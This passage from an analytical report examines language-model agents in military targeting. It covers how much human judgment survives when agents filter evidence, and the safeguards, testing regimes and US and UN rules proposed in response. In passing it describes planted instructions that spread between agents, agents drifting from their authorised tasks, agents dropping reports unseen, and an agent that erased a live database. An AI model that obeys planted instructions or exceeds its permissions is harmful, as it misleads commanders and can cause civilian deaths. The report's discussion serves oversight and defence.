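- Formal approval: a person with the authority to order the strike orders it.
- Informed judgment: that person understands the evidence on the screen, weighs it and is able to refuse.
- Control over framing: someone determines where the sensors look, what counts as suspicious and which reports reach the screen.

The commander gave formal approval and made an informed judgment about the material on the screen, but had little control over the framing beyond the original request. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) calls oversight of fast targeting "procedurally present but substantively empty" because people lack time to contest the machine's output. By its account, meaningful judgment would involve reviewing the identification, assessing proportionality and deciding whether to strike. This commander did all three,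 and more time and less automation bias would not have saved the lorry driver.

### The official position

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News in June 2026 that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". Bloomberg's Katrina Manson had reported on changes to the US doctrine for choosing targets, in a story NDTV carries as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon approved the changes in April without announcing them. The revised doctrine is not classified, but the public can read only the 2018 version.

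The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as a person initiating actions. It predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war and opponents' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It also holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tools they use. Because the chapter is about the future, it is weak evidence of what any unit may do today.

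The forecast and the official's statement can both be true, depending on which actions the AI initiates. If it launches a drone flight and a commander approves each strike, the commander still controls the use of force. The change is much greater if the AI initiates the strikes and the commander only monitors them. A strike that needs approval does not happen while the commander is busy or undecided, but a monitored strike goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

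Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that someone would always be accountable, but that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that people always choose the targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A government could therefore change the person's role without changing the software.

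David Deptula distinguishes between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it, which is a more demanding test than the Pentagon's assurance. He told Task & Purpose that the standard that matters is whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force". If the test is applied to the whole kill chain, AI only supported it in the pipe lorry case, because a person gave the order. If it is applied to each step, the agents controlled most of find and fix, and supported the commander in the target step. An officer who says that AI only supports the kill chain may be thinking only of the later steps.

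Commanders routinely answer for choices their subordinates made, so holding the commander responsible for a strike does not establish whose judgment led to it.

### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic argues in her April 2026 preprint, which has not been through peer review, that human judgment loses its effect wherever language-model agents do the fusion. Her argument would apply even if the agents were accurate. It runs roughly as follows:

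1. Proposals for governing military AI, including the text under negotiation in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, require "context-appropriate human judgment and control" or something similar.
2. To count, a person's judgment must at least be part of the explanation of why the outcome happened. It is not enough that the strike could not have gone ahead without a signature.
3. Fusion and intelligence analysis are among the main reasons why a force strikes one target and not another.
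4. Agents are attractive for this work because of their initiative, interpretation, goal-directedness and memory, and these features move the choices that shape the picture from people to software.
5. Human judgment in that part of the kill chain therefore explains too little to meet the requirement. If the requirement is a condition of ethical use, armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents there in lethal contexts.

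Most of the weight rests on the fourth premise. The table uses Davidovic's own examples of what the features offer.

| Feature | Why a headquarters would want it | Choice that moves to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The agent can task another sensor without waiting for an operator | When the evidence is sufficient, and when to ask a person |
| Interpretation | It can read patrol notes, intercepts and images together | What ambiguous reports and written rules mean |
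| Goal-directedness | It can turn an order to keep air superiority over a sector into smaller tasks, and reorder them | What the commander's order means in practice |
| Memory | It can match new radar data to a pattern that came before an earlier ambush | Which past cases are relevant now |

She describes the result as a loss of two kinds of authority. Normative authority is the right and power to make morally and legally important choices. Epistemic authority, as she uses the term, is the right and obligation to form the well-founded beliefs behind those choices. For example, an agent may have a record that a tree's shade once altered a vehicle's colour. This time it might accept a lower confidence score or send a second sensor. Either choice, made by the agent rather than a person, could determine whether the vehicle is presented to the commander as a target.

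Memory also makes an agent's mistakes harder to recognise. The agent may respond differently to two scenes that look identical to an officer, who then cannot tell whether it drew on relevant history or made a mistake.

In the pipe lorry case, the orchestrator's version of the commander's request shows goal-directedness, and its choice of where to send the drone shows initiative. Its interpretation of what was relevant led to the dropped report.

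### Developers, supervisors and the final say

Davidovic considers three ways people might still be exercising judgment. One is through the developers and testers, who made their judgments before anyone used the system. She accepts that people need not decide at every step, but argues that when their decisions are too far removed from the outcome, their intentions no longer explain it. She thinks this is true of agents that set their own sub-goals and revise their plans from stored experience. She calls how far is too far one of the most important questions in the debate, but offers no way to measure it.

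Another possibility is for people to supervise the agents as they work. Davidovic takes this seriously, but doubts that anyone could follow so much processing without another AI tool, which would also have to interpret what it monitored. The supervisors would then be judging whether the agents were performing properly, not whether a vehicle is a launcher. She leaves open whether that would be enough.

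Davidovic compares the commander who makes the final decision to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer. The officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun, but leaves out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person in good faith. Anyone explaining the mistake would look first at what the officer left out.

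The comparison fits the pipe lorry well, except that the officer is a person. The officer's judgment, not the prosecutor's, shaped the case, and an inquiry could ask the officer about the alibi. Nobody made the corresponding judgment about the villager's report. This suggests that Davidovic's argument is stronger as a claim about the whole kill chain than about the commander. Agents remove the analysts' judgment from the chain, but the commander may have had no more control over framing when analysts did the filtering.

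Her first premise needs more support. The UN text concerns autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems. The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, compares the wording that allies use. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", Britain "appropriate human oversight", and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies who must control the framing. Davidovic has criticised such language as vague, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where she works. A government could accept everything she says about agents and still deny that they breach its policy. To answer that objection, she has to appeal to the purposes behind the wording, which she lists as safety, tracing responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability. Tracing responsibility gives her the strongest support,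 because an inquiry into the pipe lorry would find nobody who had decided to ignore the villager.

### What a human staff provides

Commanders have always relied on staffs to filter and interpret information. A human analyst could also have dropped the villager's report, and the commander would have approved the same strike. If relying on other people's selection meant that the commander wasn't really deciding, that would have been true of most orders from large headquarters long before AI. The case against agents therefore has to rest on how they differ from a staff.

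One difference between an analyst and an agent is that an army can discipline an analyst who ignores a report, and the analyst knows it. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) argues, against Davidovic, that commanders should treat agents as subordinates, give them clear intent and let them work without constant supervision. But Nichols concedes that ordering an agent into a position does not make it answerable, as it would a person. His solution is that commanders own every authority and every risk. This keeps someone responsible, but it doesn't replace the analyst who had a personal reason to be careful. Nichols also bases his advice partly on running dozens of agents in his basement to search for underpriced computer hardware, which is weak evidence about targeting.

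Shared training matters because it makes colleagues predictable. An officer who took the same courses as an analyst knows roughly what the analyst would find suspicious, and what a tired or inexperienced one would miss. Agents are less predictable. Nichols cites test results in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Human staff can also be unfamiliar to a commander. The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to act on a recommendation from an ally's AI model. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met spent 16 hours building the picture behind it.

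A commander can also ask an analyst what they left out and what would change their mind. The analyst may remember the water company, or may have objected before anyone asked. An agent will answer the same questions, but the reason it gives may not have influenced its original choice. One advantage of an agent is that engineers can change the rule for what counts as suspicious and rerun the search on the same data, whereas an analyst who has seen the answer cannot start afresh.

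Speed allows a mistake to be repeated more often. An analyst who wrongly discards reports about building work affects the cases on one shift, and a colleague may notice after the third or fourth case. An orchestrator that serves a whole theatre of operations could make the same mistake 500 times in an afternoon. If somebody noticed, engineers could also correct it everywhere at once.

These are differences of degree, and a careless or overworked staff could do worse than good software. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* sees a difference in kind, arguing that most earlier technology affected only the input to a human decision, whereas AI "reaches the verdict itself". That claim is too strong for decision support, where the software's verdict is still an input to the commander's. The long history of staffs shows that a commander can still make the decision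 when others have framed the situation. But that history supports trusting a new set of agents only to the extent that commanders can question, predict and correct them as they can a staff.

### Deciding the framing in advance

A commander could also exercise judgment earlier, by setting rules for the agents. One rule might require a drone to film the nearest houses before the orchestrator recommends any vehicle. Another might forbid the orchestrator to drop any report from within two kilometres. The screen would then show the trench and the villager's report because a person had decided that such things matter. Similarly, on a larger scale, War on the Rocks recommends that allied governments agree now which judgments should remain human.

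Davidovic replies that a language model would interpret the rules. This is a good objection to a rule such as "keep all relevant reports", but a weaker one to "show every report from within two kilometres", which ordinary code can apply. She also recommends that parts of the orchestration layer not depend on a language model's interpretation. If those parts determine when the agents consult a person and what they must show, the shift of authority in her fourth premise depends partly on how the system is designed.

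Her conclusion therefore applies best to agents that can act without asking permission. She limits it to a subset of agents used in lethal work. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn more generally that criticism of one type of military system does not always apply to another. For example, an orchestrator that must ask an officer for the drone has less initiative than the agents she describes, although it still chooses when to ask.

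Like a fixed fusion pipeline, such rules cover only what somebody foresaw, which may not include water pipes. Human staff also work from standing orders, but their training helps them fill the gaps, and an analyst can ask the commander when an order does not fit. An agent can raise a problem only if it detects one, and it may apply a bad rule to hundreds of vehicles before it does.

Answerability shifts to the people who wrote and approved the rules, so an inquiry must be able to identify them. Bode (2026), in a statement to a UN meeting in June, called for documentation to share knowledge, concerns and risks across the chain of command, because nobody can consider a system's use in isolation from the earlier stages of its life. If a tester had noticed that the detector mistook pipes for missile canisters, the commander would have needed to know.

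### What an evidence trail can restore

The system could also keep a record of every sensor it tasked and every report it dropped. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* already requires something like this for weapons. Technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A bill in the House of Representatives would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

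The Cipher Brief recommends that the software log why it chose one course of action over another. A log of actions is more dependable, because ordinary code can record that the orchestrator retrieved the villager's report and excluded it, while the orchestrator's stated reason for excluding it is text generated by a language model.

The record has to be searchable as well as complete. If the orchestrator dropped 4,000 reports that day, reading them at ten seconds each would take 11 hours. A search for dropped reports from within two kilometres of the wood might return 15, which would take two and a half minutes to read. A commander who thought to run that search would have found the water company and gained some control over the framing, but only after the agents had finished.

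The log would show that the drone had not flown over the village, but it would not show the trench, because no sensor had taken a picture of it. With three hours left, the commander could order the flight, but the Australian commander, who had 90 seconds, could not.

Agents may be better than people at recording what they ignored, because analysts rarely write it down. But an analyst can explain an odd choice, while someone reading an agent's log needs enough training to recognise one. The Cove proposes that legal officers ask whether the target is lawful on evidence held independently of the AI. For the pipe lorry, they would have found no such evidence, because the agents had selected all the evidence there was.

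### Why Davidovic rejects a ban

In a summary of her paper, Davidovic calls a ban on language-model agents for fusion and battle management the "logical implication" of her argument. She nevertheless considers a ban unrealistic because companies are building and selling such agents, armed forces already use some forms of them, and other industries rely on them for similar work. She thinks an unenforceable ban would itself become a fiction.

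These reasons to doubt that a ban would work do not justify using the agents. Davidovic accepts this, since she says it is still worth asking whether a ban would be right in an ideal world. She also concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with agents for fusion, which weakens the claim that it is too late for a ban. Enforcement is the more serious difficulty, because a fixed pipeline and an agent can put the same symbol on the same map, and an outside inspector would need access to classified software to tell which had produced it.

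Her practical advice is to stop treating a person's final approval as a main safeguard and to put the effort into testing and technical limits. An armed force could do this without accepting that the commander's approval is "window dressing". The commander at the wood could still have refused the strike because the expected civilian harm was too high, or because the drone video looked wrong. But the review did not protect the lorry driver from the loss of a report, because the commander had no reason to look for it.

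## Safeguards in design, testing and law

No single check would catch every error in the launcher examples. For instance, a link to the original image can help people spot an invented sighting, but not recover a report that the orchestrator dropped. The table lists eight safeguards and the failures they address. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how long these safeguards take in a targeting headquarters, so the times in the last column are estimates.

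| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Likely cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance attached to every claim | Invented statements | Almost none to record, minutes to read |
| Tracking of shared origins | Double counting | Seconds, if every report lists its sources |
| Expiry dates on reference data | Outdated records | Minutes with an existing image, hours or days for a new one |
| "Unknown" as a permitted answer | Guesses that look like findings | An analyst's time for each unknown |
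| Independent check from raw data | Mistakes and omissions in agents' summaries | Minutes per target |
| Restricted access for each agent | Planted instructions that spread | Little, until an agent needs data it cannot reach |
| Mandatory pauses in defined cases | Hasty approval | The length of the pause |
| Limit on recommendations per reviewer | Overload | A queue, unless the headquarters adds staff |

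### How well the evidence supports each one

Tracking shared origins is the safeguard with the best evidence. Each original observation would get a permanent number, and every later report would list the numbers of the observations it rests on. If an ally's message and an intercept listed the same number, the software would not count them as independent. Bara proved that the wording of reports cannot supply this information, and the strongest models that Shao and colleagues tested combined evidence almost perfectly when they had it. The method fails if an ally will not reveal where its message came from. The software then has to treat the reports as possibly related, which makes its answer less precise.

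Provenance records also let ordinary code reject a sentence that cites a nonexistent image. Braga and colleagues would extend provenance to instructions, so that every command to an agent comes from an authenticated source in the chain of command. But a provenance label alone may not change a language model's answer, as Metales and colleagues found with two of their models. It is safer to have code calculate the odds using the provenance record.

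An expiry date would stop the software from using an old record to support a recommendation until somebody verified the record again. The strike on the school in Minab is the main evidence for this safeguard. The strike also suggests that warnings are not enough, since staff reportedly ignored several. But if a database holds 10,000 sites and each check takes 20 minutes, a one-year limit would require about nine hours of analysts' work a day, and a 90-day limit about 37. Analysts under pressure might renew the date without checking, so the system should also record which image they used.

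Agents need a way to report that the receiver is broken or the picture is too blurred, as distinct from reporting that nothing is there. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The added workload depends on how often agents answer "unknown". If they did so for 100 vehicles an hour and each took an analyst ten minutes, the headquarters would need 17 analysts for that task alone. No published trial appears to have measured whether giving agents this option reduces targeting mistakes.

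In an independent check, an analyst or a separate model would receive the raw image without the label and answer an open question about what it shows. In the legal-document experiment by Zhang and colleagues, lead agents that could read the documents still failed to flag most of the contradictions, so access to the raw data does not ensure that a checker will catch errors. The check also cannot reveal a trench that no sensor has filmed.

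Restricted access limits how far a planted instruction can spread. Braga and colleagues would add identity checks on other agents and continuous monitoring for "task drift", in which an agent's actions depart from its authorised objective. The attack tests they cite show that protection is needed, but don't measure how well these measures would work.

The case for mandatory pauses and workload limits rests mostly on indirect evidence that people rely more on machines when they have less time. A headquarters could require a pause when a site is near a school, when the identification depends on one old record, or when the agents' outputs conflict. A countdown by itself would achieve little, because a reviewer can wait for it to end and then approve the target. The system could instead require the reviewer to open the original image and record what it shows. Crews defending themselves against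 incoming missiles would need an exemption.

If each reviewer is limited to 12 recommendations an hour, 20 reviewers can handle 240. A headquarters that wanted 1,000 an hour would need 84 reviewers. With only 20, the agents' ranking would determine which 240 recommendations anyone saw, so a limit meant to protect human judgment would give the software more influence. Testers would therefore have to examine the ranking as well as the recommendations.

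### Testing the agents and the staff together

In *Testing the Limits*, Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey argue that testing a model alone reveals little about how it will perform in a headquarters. They want tests to include the data, displays, operators, command structure and pace of work. A model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do much worse when people have seconds to deal with each answer.

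Braga and his colleagues propose five measures for testing a future prototype in a simulated joint exercise.

| Measure | What testers would record | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-cycle gain | Time saved in producing options, compared with people alone | Leaves out the time for approval |
| Recommendation quality | Precision and recall against experts' courses of action | The experts may share a mistake |
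| Traceability | Share of recommendations with a complete chain of evidence | The chain may lead to an outdated record |
| Safety under attack | How often planted instructions succeed, and how often the system detects task drift | Covers only attacks the testers thought of |
| Cost of human oversight | How often people override the system, and how long approval takes | A low override rate has two possible meanings |

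Precision is the share of the system's proposals that the experts consider sound, and recall is the share of the experts' sound options that the system finds. If the experts list 20 sound options and the system proposes ten, eight of which are on the list, its precision is 80 per cent and its recall 40 per cent. Precision matters more for a commander who needs one workable plan, but low recall matters if the missing options include the one that would harm the fewest civilians.

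The first and last measures should be read together, because a system that produces options 20 minutes sooner saves only five minutes if staff need 15 minutes longer to check them.

The override rate does not show what share of errors reviewers catch, so it needs a second measurement. If reviewers reject 2 per cent of recommendations, perhaps 2 per cent were wrong and they caught them all, or perhaps 10 per cent were wrong and they caught one in five. Testers can tell the difference by planting known errors. In the launcher example, they might add to the data a depot that closed six years ago, send the same intercept through two agents, or hide an instruction in a social-media post. They should also remove a real launcher from the imagery agent's findings to see whether anyone notices.

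The more errors testers plant, the more precisely they can estimate how often reviewers miss them. If reviewers catch all of 60 independent errors, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below 5 per cent. But the errors have to be rare, because reviewers who meet one every few minutes will be unusually alert. If 1 per cent of recommendations contain a planted error, testers need 6,000 recommendations for 60 errors. If each reviewer checks 12 recommendations an hour, that takes 500 hours, or 25 hours for each of 20 reviewers.

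Testers would then have to repeat the exercise at the pace the force expects in war. At 50 recommendations an hour per reviewer, 6,000 would take 120 reviewer-hours, and the change in the catch rate would show how the extra speed affected reviewers' accuracy. Some teams should work on the same cases without the agents, to give an error rate for comparison. Because people improve with practice, half the teams should start with the software and half without it. Testers should do all of this in an exercise, since a planted target in a live queue could lead to a real strike.

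Such a test is valid only for the version tested. After the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven with other models, results from staff working with Claude would not have applied to staff working with the new models. A shorter test with planted errors could show whether performance had changed enough to require another full exercise.

### Who would do the testing

The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation tests systems under realistic conditions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee wants this office to ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI work "against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The two plans are hard to reconcile because an exercise with trained reviewers, realistic data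 and people playing the enemy is expensive.

The House Armed Services Committee's bill would create a central repository of existing government, university and commercial test facilities, with regional hubs. This could help testers find a suitable range or laboratory, but a list of facilities does not provide people who know how to test a team of agents.

Congress has already ordered a broader assessment of the Pentagon's AI. The 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets defence policy, requires a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and assessments of major systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the act sets no minimum performance. It also counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven easily meets that threshold, but the definition would exclude a targeting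 agent that 30 people at one headquarters built for themselves.

This gap adds weight to the defence official's doubt, reported by Defense One, that anyone can govern every agent, though the official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, described a company whose agent had erased a live database. He said the danger was a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". A register of each agent's owner and permissions would at least show the Pentagon which agents it had to govern, but not which of them worked.

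The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence also shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, according to the department's report to Congress, which Shoker and Dorsey cite. The report credits the centre with a map layer for Maven that shows the civilian environment. It also mentions an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent in an army exercise. The figure measures time rather than accuracy, and nobody has independently verified it.

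### What the law means by "feasible"

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out the main legal duties. Under Article 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

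Article 50 of the protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt that person's status. Article 52 requires them to presume, when in doubt, that a place normally used by civilians, such as a house or a school, is not being used for military purposes. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its law-of-war manual requires feasible precautions and, since 2023, has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

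None of these rules gives a percentage, so an 80 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher does not settle whether the commander may attack it. The rules do make it important for the commander to know about any doubt. If the imagery agent writes "possibly a timber lorry" and the orchestrator leaves that out, the commander may never realise there is doubt to resolve.

Many governments define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Those circumstances include the time available. A commander cannot wait 18 minutes for a drone if the launcher's crew will fire in five, but the same check is plainly feasible when the target is a building on a list that staff prepared weeks before a war.

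Better software can make more precautions feasible, and Shoker and Dorsey argue that the capacity to take them can raise the legal standard. For example, if a program needs ten seconds to search the past week's images for signs of children, a commander would struggle to explain why nobody ran it. A force that buys software to speed up attacks could therefore have more checks to make.

A harder case arises when the attacker has created the shortage of time. A force that chooses to strike 1,000 targets in a day leaves its staff little time for each one. There is a good military reason to hit air defences and missile sites at the same moment, because the enemy could otherwise move or fire them. That reason does not apply to an administrative building that could wait until the second day. Even when the campaign as a whole justifies a fast tempo, that does not excuse skipping an easy check on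 a particular target.

### A directive written for weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in warfare, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. The directive requires human judgment. Basumallik and colleagues explain that senior officials must also normally review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces use it. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

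Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, keeps the usual definition of an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets itself. A system that only recommends targets does not meet this definition. Software that proposes 1,000 targets a day might therefore need neither of the two high-level reviews that a small drone might need if it can attack one vehicle on its own.

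The timing of the reviews also fits agents poorly. A weapon has a recognisable point at which development ends and use begins, but a headquarters can change a language model, connect another database or set an agent to run without a request, and each change could alter what the commander receives. The requirement for human judgment is harder to apply to decision support than to a weapon, because a person's approval of every strike appears to satisfy it even if the agents chose where to look and what to leave out.

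The House version of the 2027 authorisation bill would close part of this gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the revised policy would have to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including developing targets and choosing weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change". He pointed out that a traditional planning staff has built-in checks because people with different expertise examine the same plan.

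President Trump separately ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon has done so, or whether an update would cover decision support.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

Only the 2026 act is law. Besides the assessments, it requires a security framework for AI that addresses data poisoning and tampering, which is directly relevant to planted records. However, the Pentagon must weigh the benefits against how much development would slow. The act also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it waives Directive 3000.09. A committee of senior officials must propose a policy on advanced AI by 31 January 2027, but Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own.

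The bills for 2027 would go further:

| Proposal | Provisions relevant to decision support |
|---|---|
| Senate authorisation bill | Records of the data and logic behind target selection; training to question and override AI; tests in realistic conditions; a repository of failures |
| House authorisation bill | Extension of Directive 3000.09 to AI that influences the use of force; reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
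| AI Guardrails Act | Few, because it consists mainly of three prohibitions |
| Sen. Adam Schiff's bill | Tests with a realistic civilian presence; a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements |

The Senate bill would also sort systems into two tiers by risk, with a required level of human judgment for each. The bill's repository would include near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. These could be especially useful for agents, because when a reviewer catches an agent's error, there is a record of what almost happened and no one has been killed.

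Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, from certain surveillance of people in the United States, and from lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The defence secretary could waive the restriction on lethal force in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. The Senate authorisation bill contains the same three prohibitions without that waiver. Neither bill prohibits software from recommending a target to a person.

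Just Security identifies a gap that matters more for multi-agent systems. The bills focus on the final decision to use force and contain little about earlier steps, such as developing and nominating targets. They also do not address the pace of operations or how much time and information a reviewer needs, so a headquarters could comply with every human-judgment provision and still give each reviewer 72 seconds.

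The provisions may not become law this year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version. Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire, and Democratic chairs will start again in the new Congress.

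### The talks in Geneva and the REAIM summits

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Seven countries, including Brazil, asked the November 2026 review conference to open negotiations on a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

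In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on a binding treaty. On 21 November the conference instead gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding commitments.

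Even a binding treaty on these terms might not cover decision support, because the talks concern autonomous weapons. It could still influence decision support indirectly, for example if governments agreed on what counts as adequate human control and then applied that standard there too.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, cover all military uses of AI, not only weapons. They produce non-binding political declarations. At the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, about a third of the participating countries endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

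### Would new rules slow a force, or add anything?

Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo of 9 January 2026 that "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, takes a more moderate position. He supports congressional oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty would be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

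This objection is serious for mandatory pauses when a target is about to move, but it applies much less to the other safeguards, because computers can record provenance in the background and staff can re-verify buildings before a war begins. A rule can set different limits for a missile in flight, a mobile launcher and a headquarters building. Even then, delays will cause the force to miss some targets, and governments that adopt such rules have to accept that.

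Others object that the existing law is enough. It already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, and commanders remain responsible for attacks whatever software they use. General duties also stay relevant longer than technical ones, since a law that specified tests for the language models of 2026 could be out of date within a year or two. Just Security reports that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means in Pentagon policy.

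Existing law forbids commanders from skipping feasible checks, but Article 57 does not specify which records a headquarters must keep, how many targets one person may review, or what tests a system must pass before use. Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers decision-support software. Shoker and Dorsey want governments to prove before deployment that people can meet their legal duties with such a system. At present, an investigator checking whether a reviewer had time to verify a target would depend on whatever logs the armed force chose to keep.
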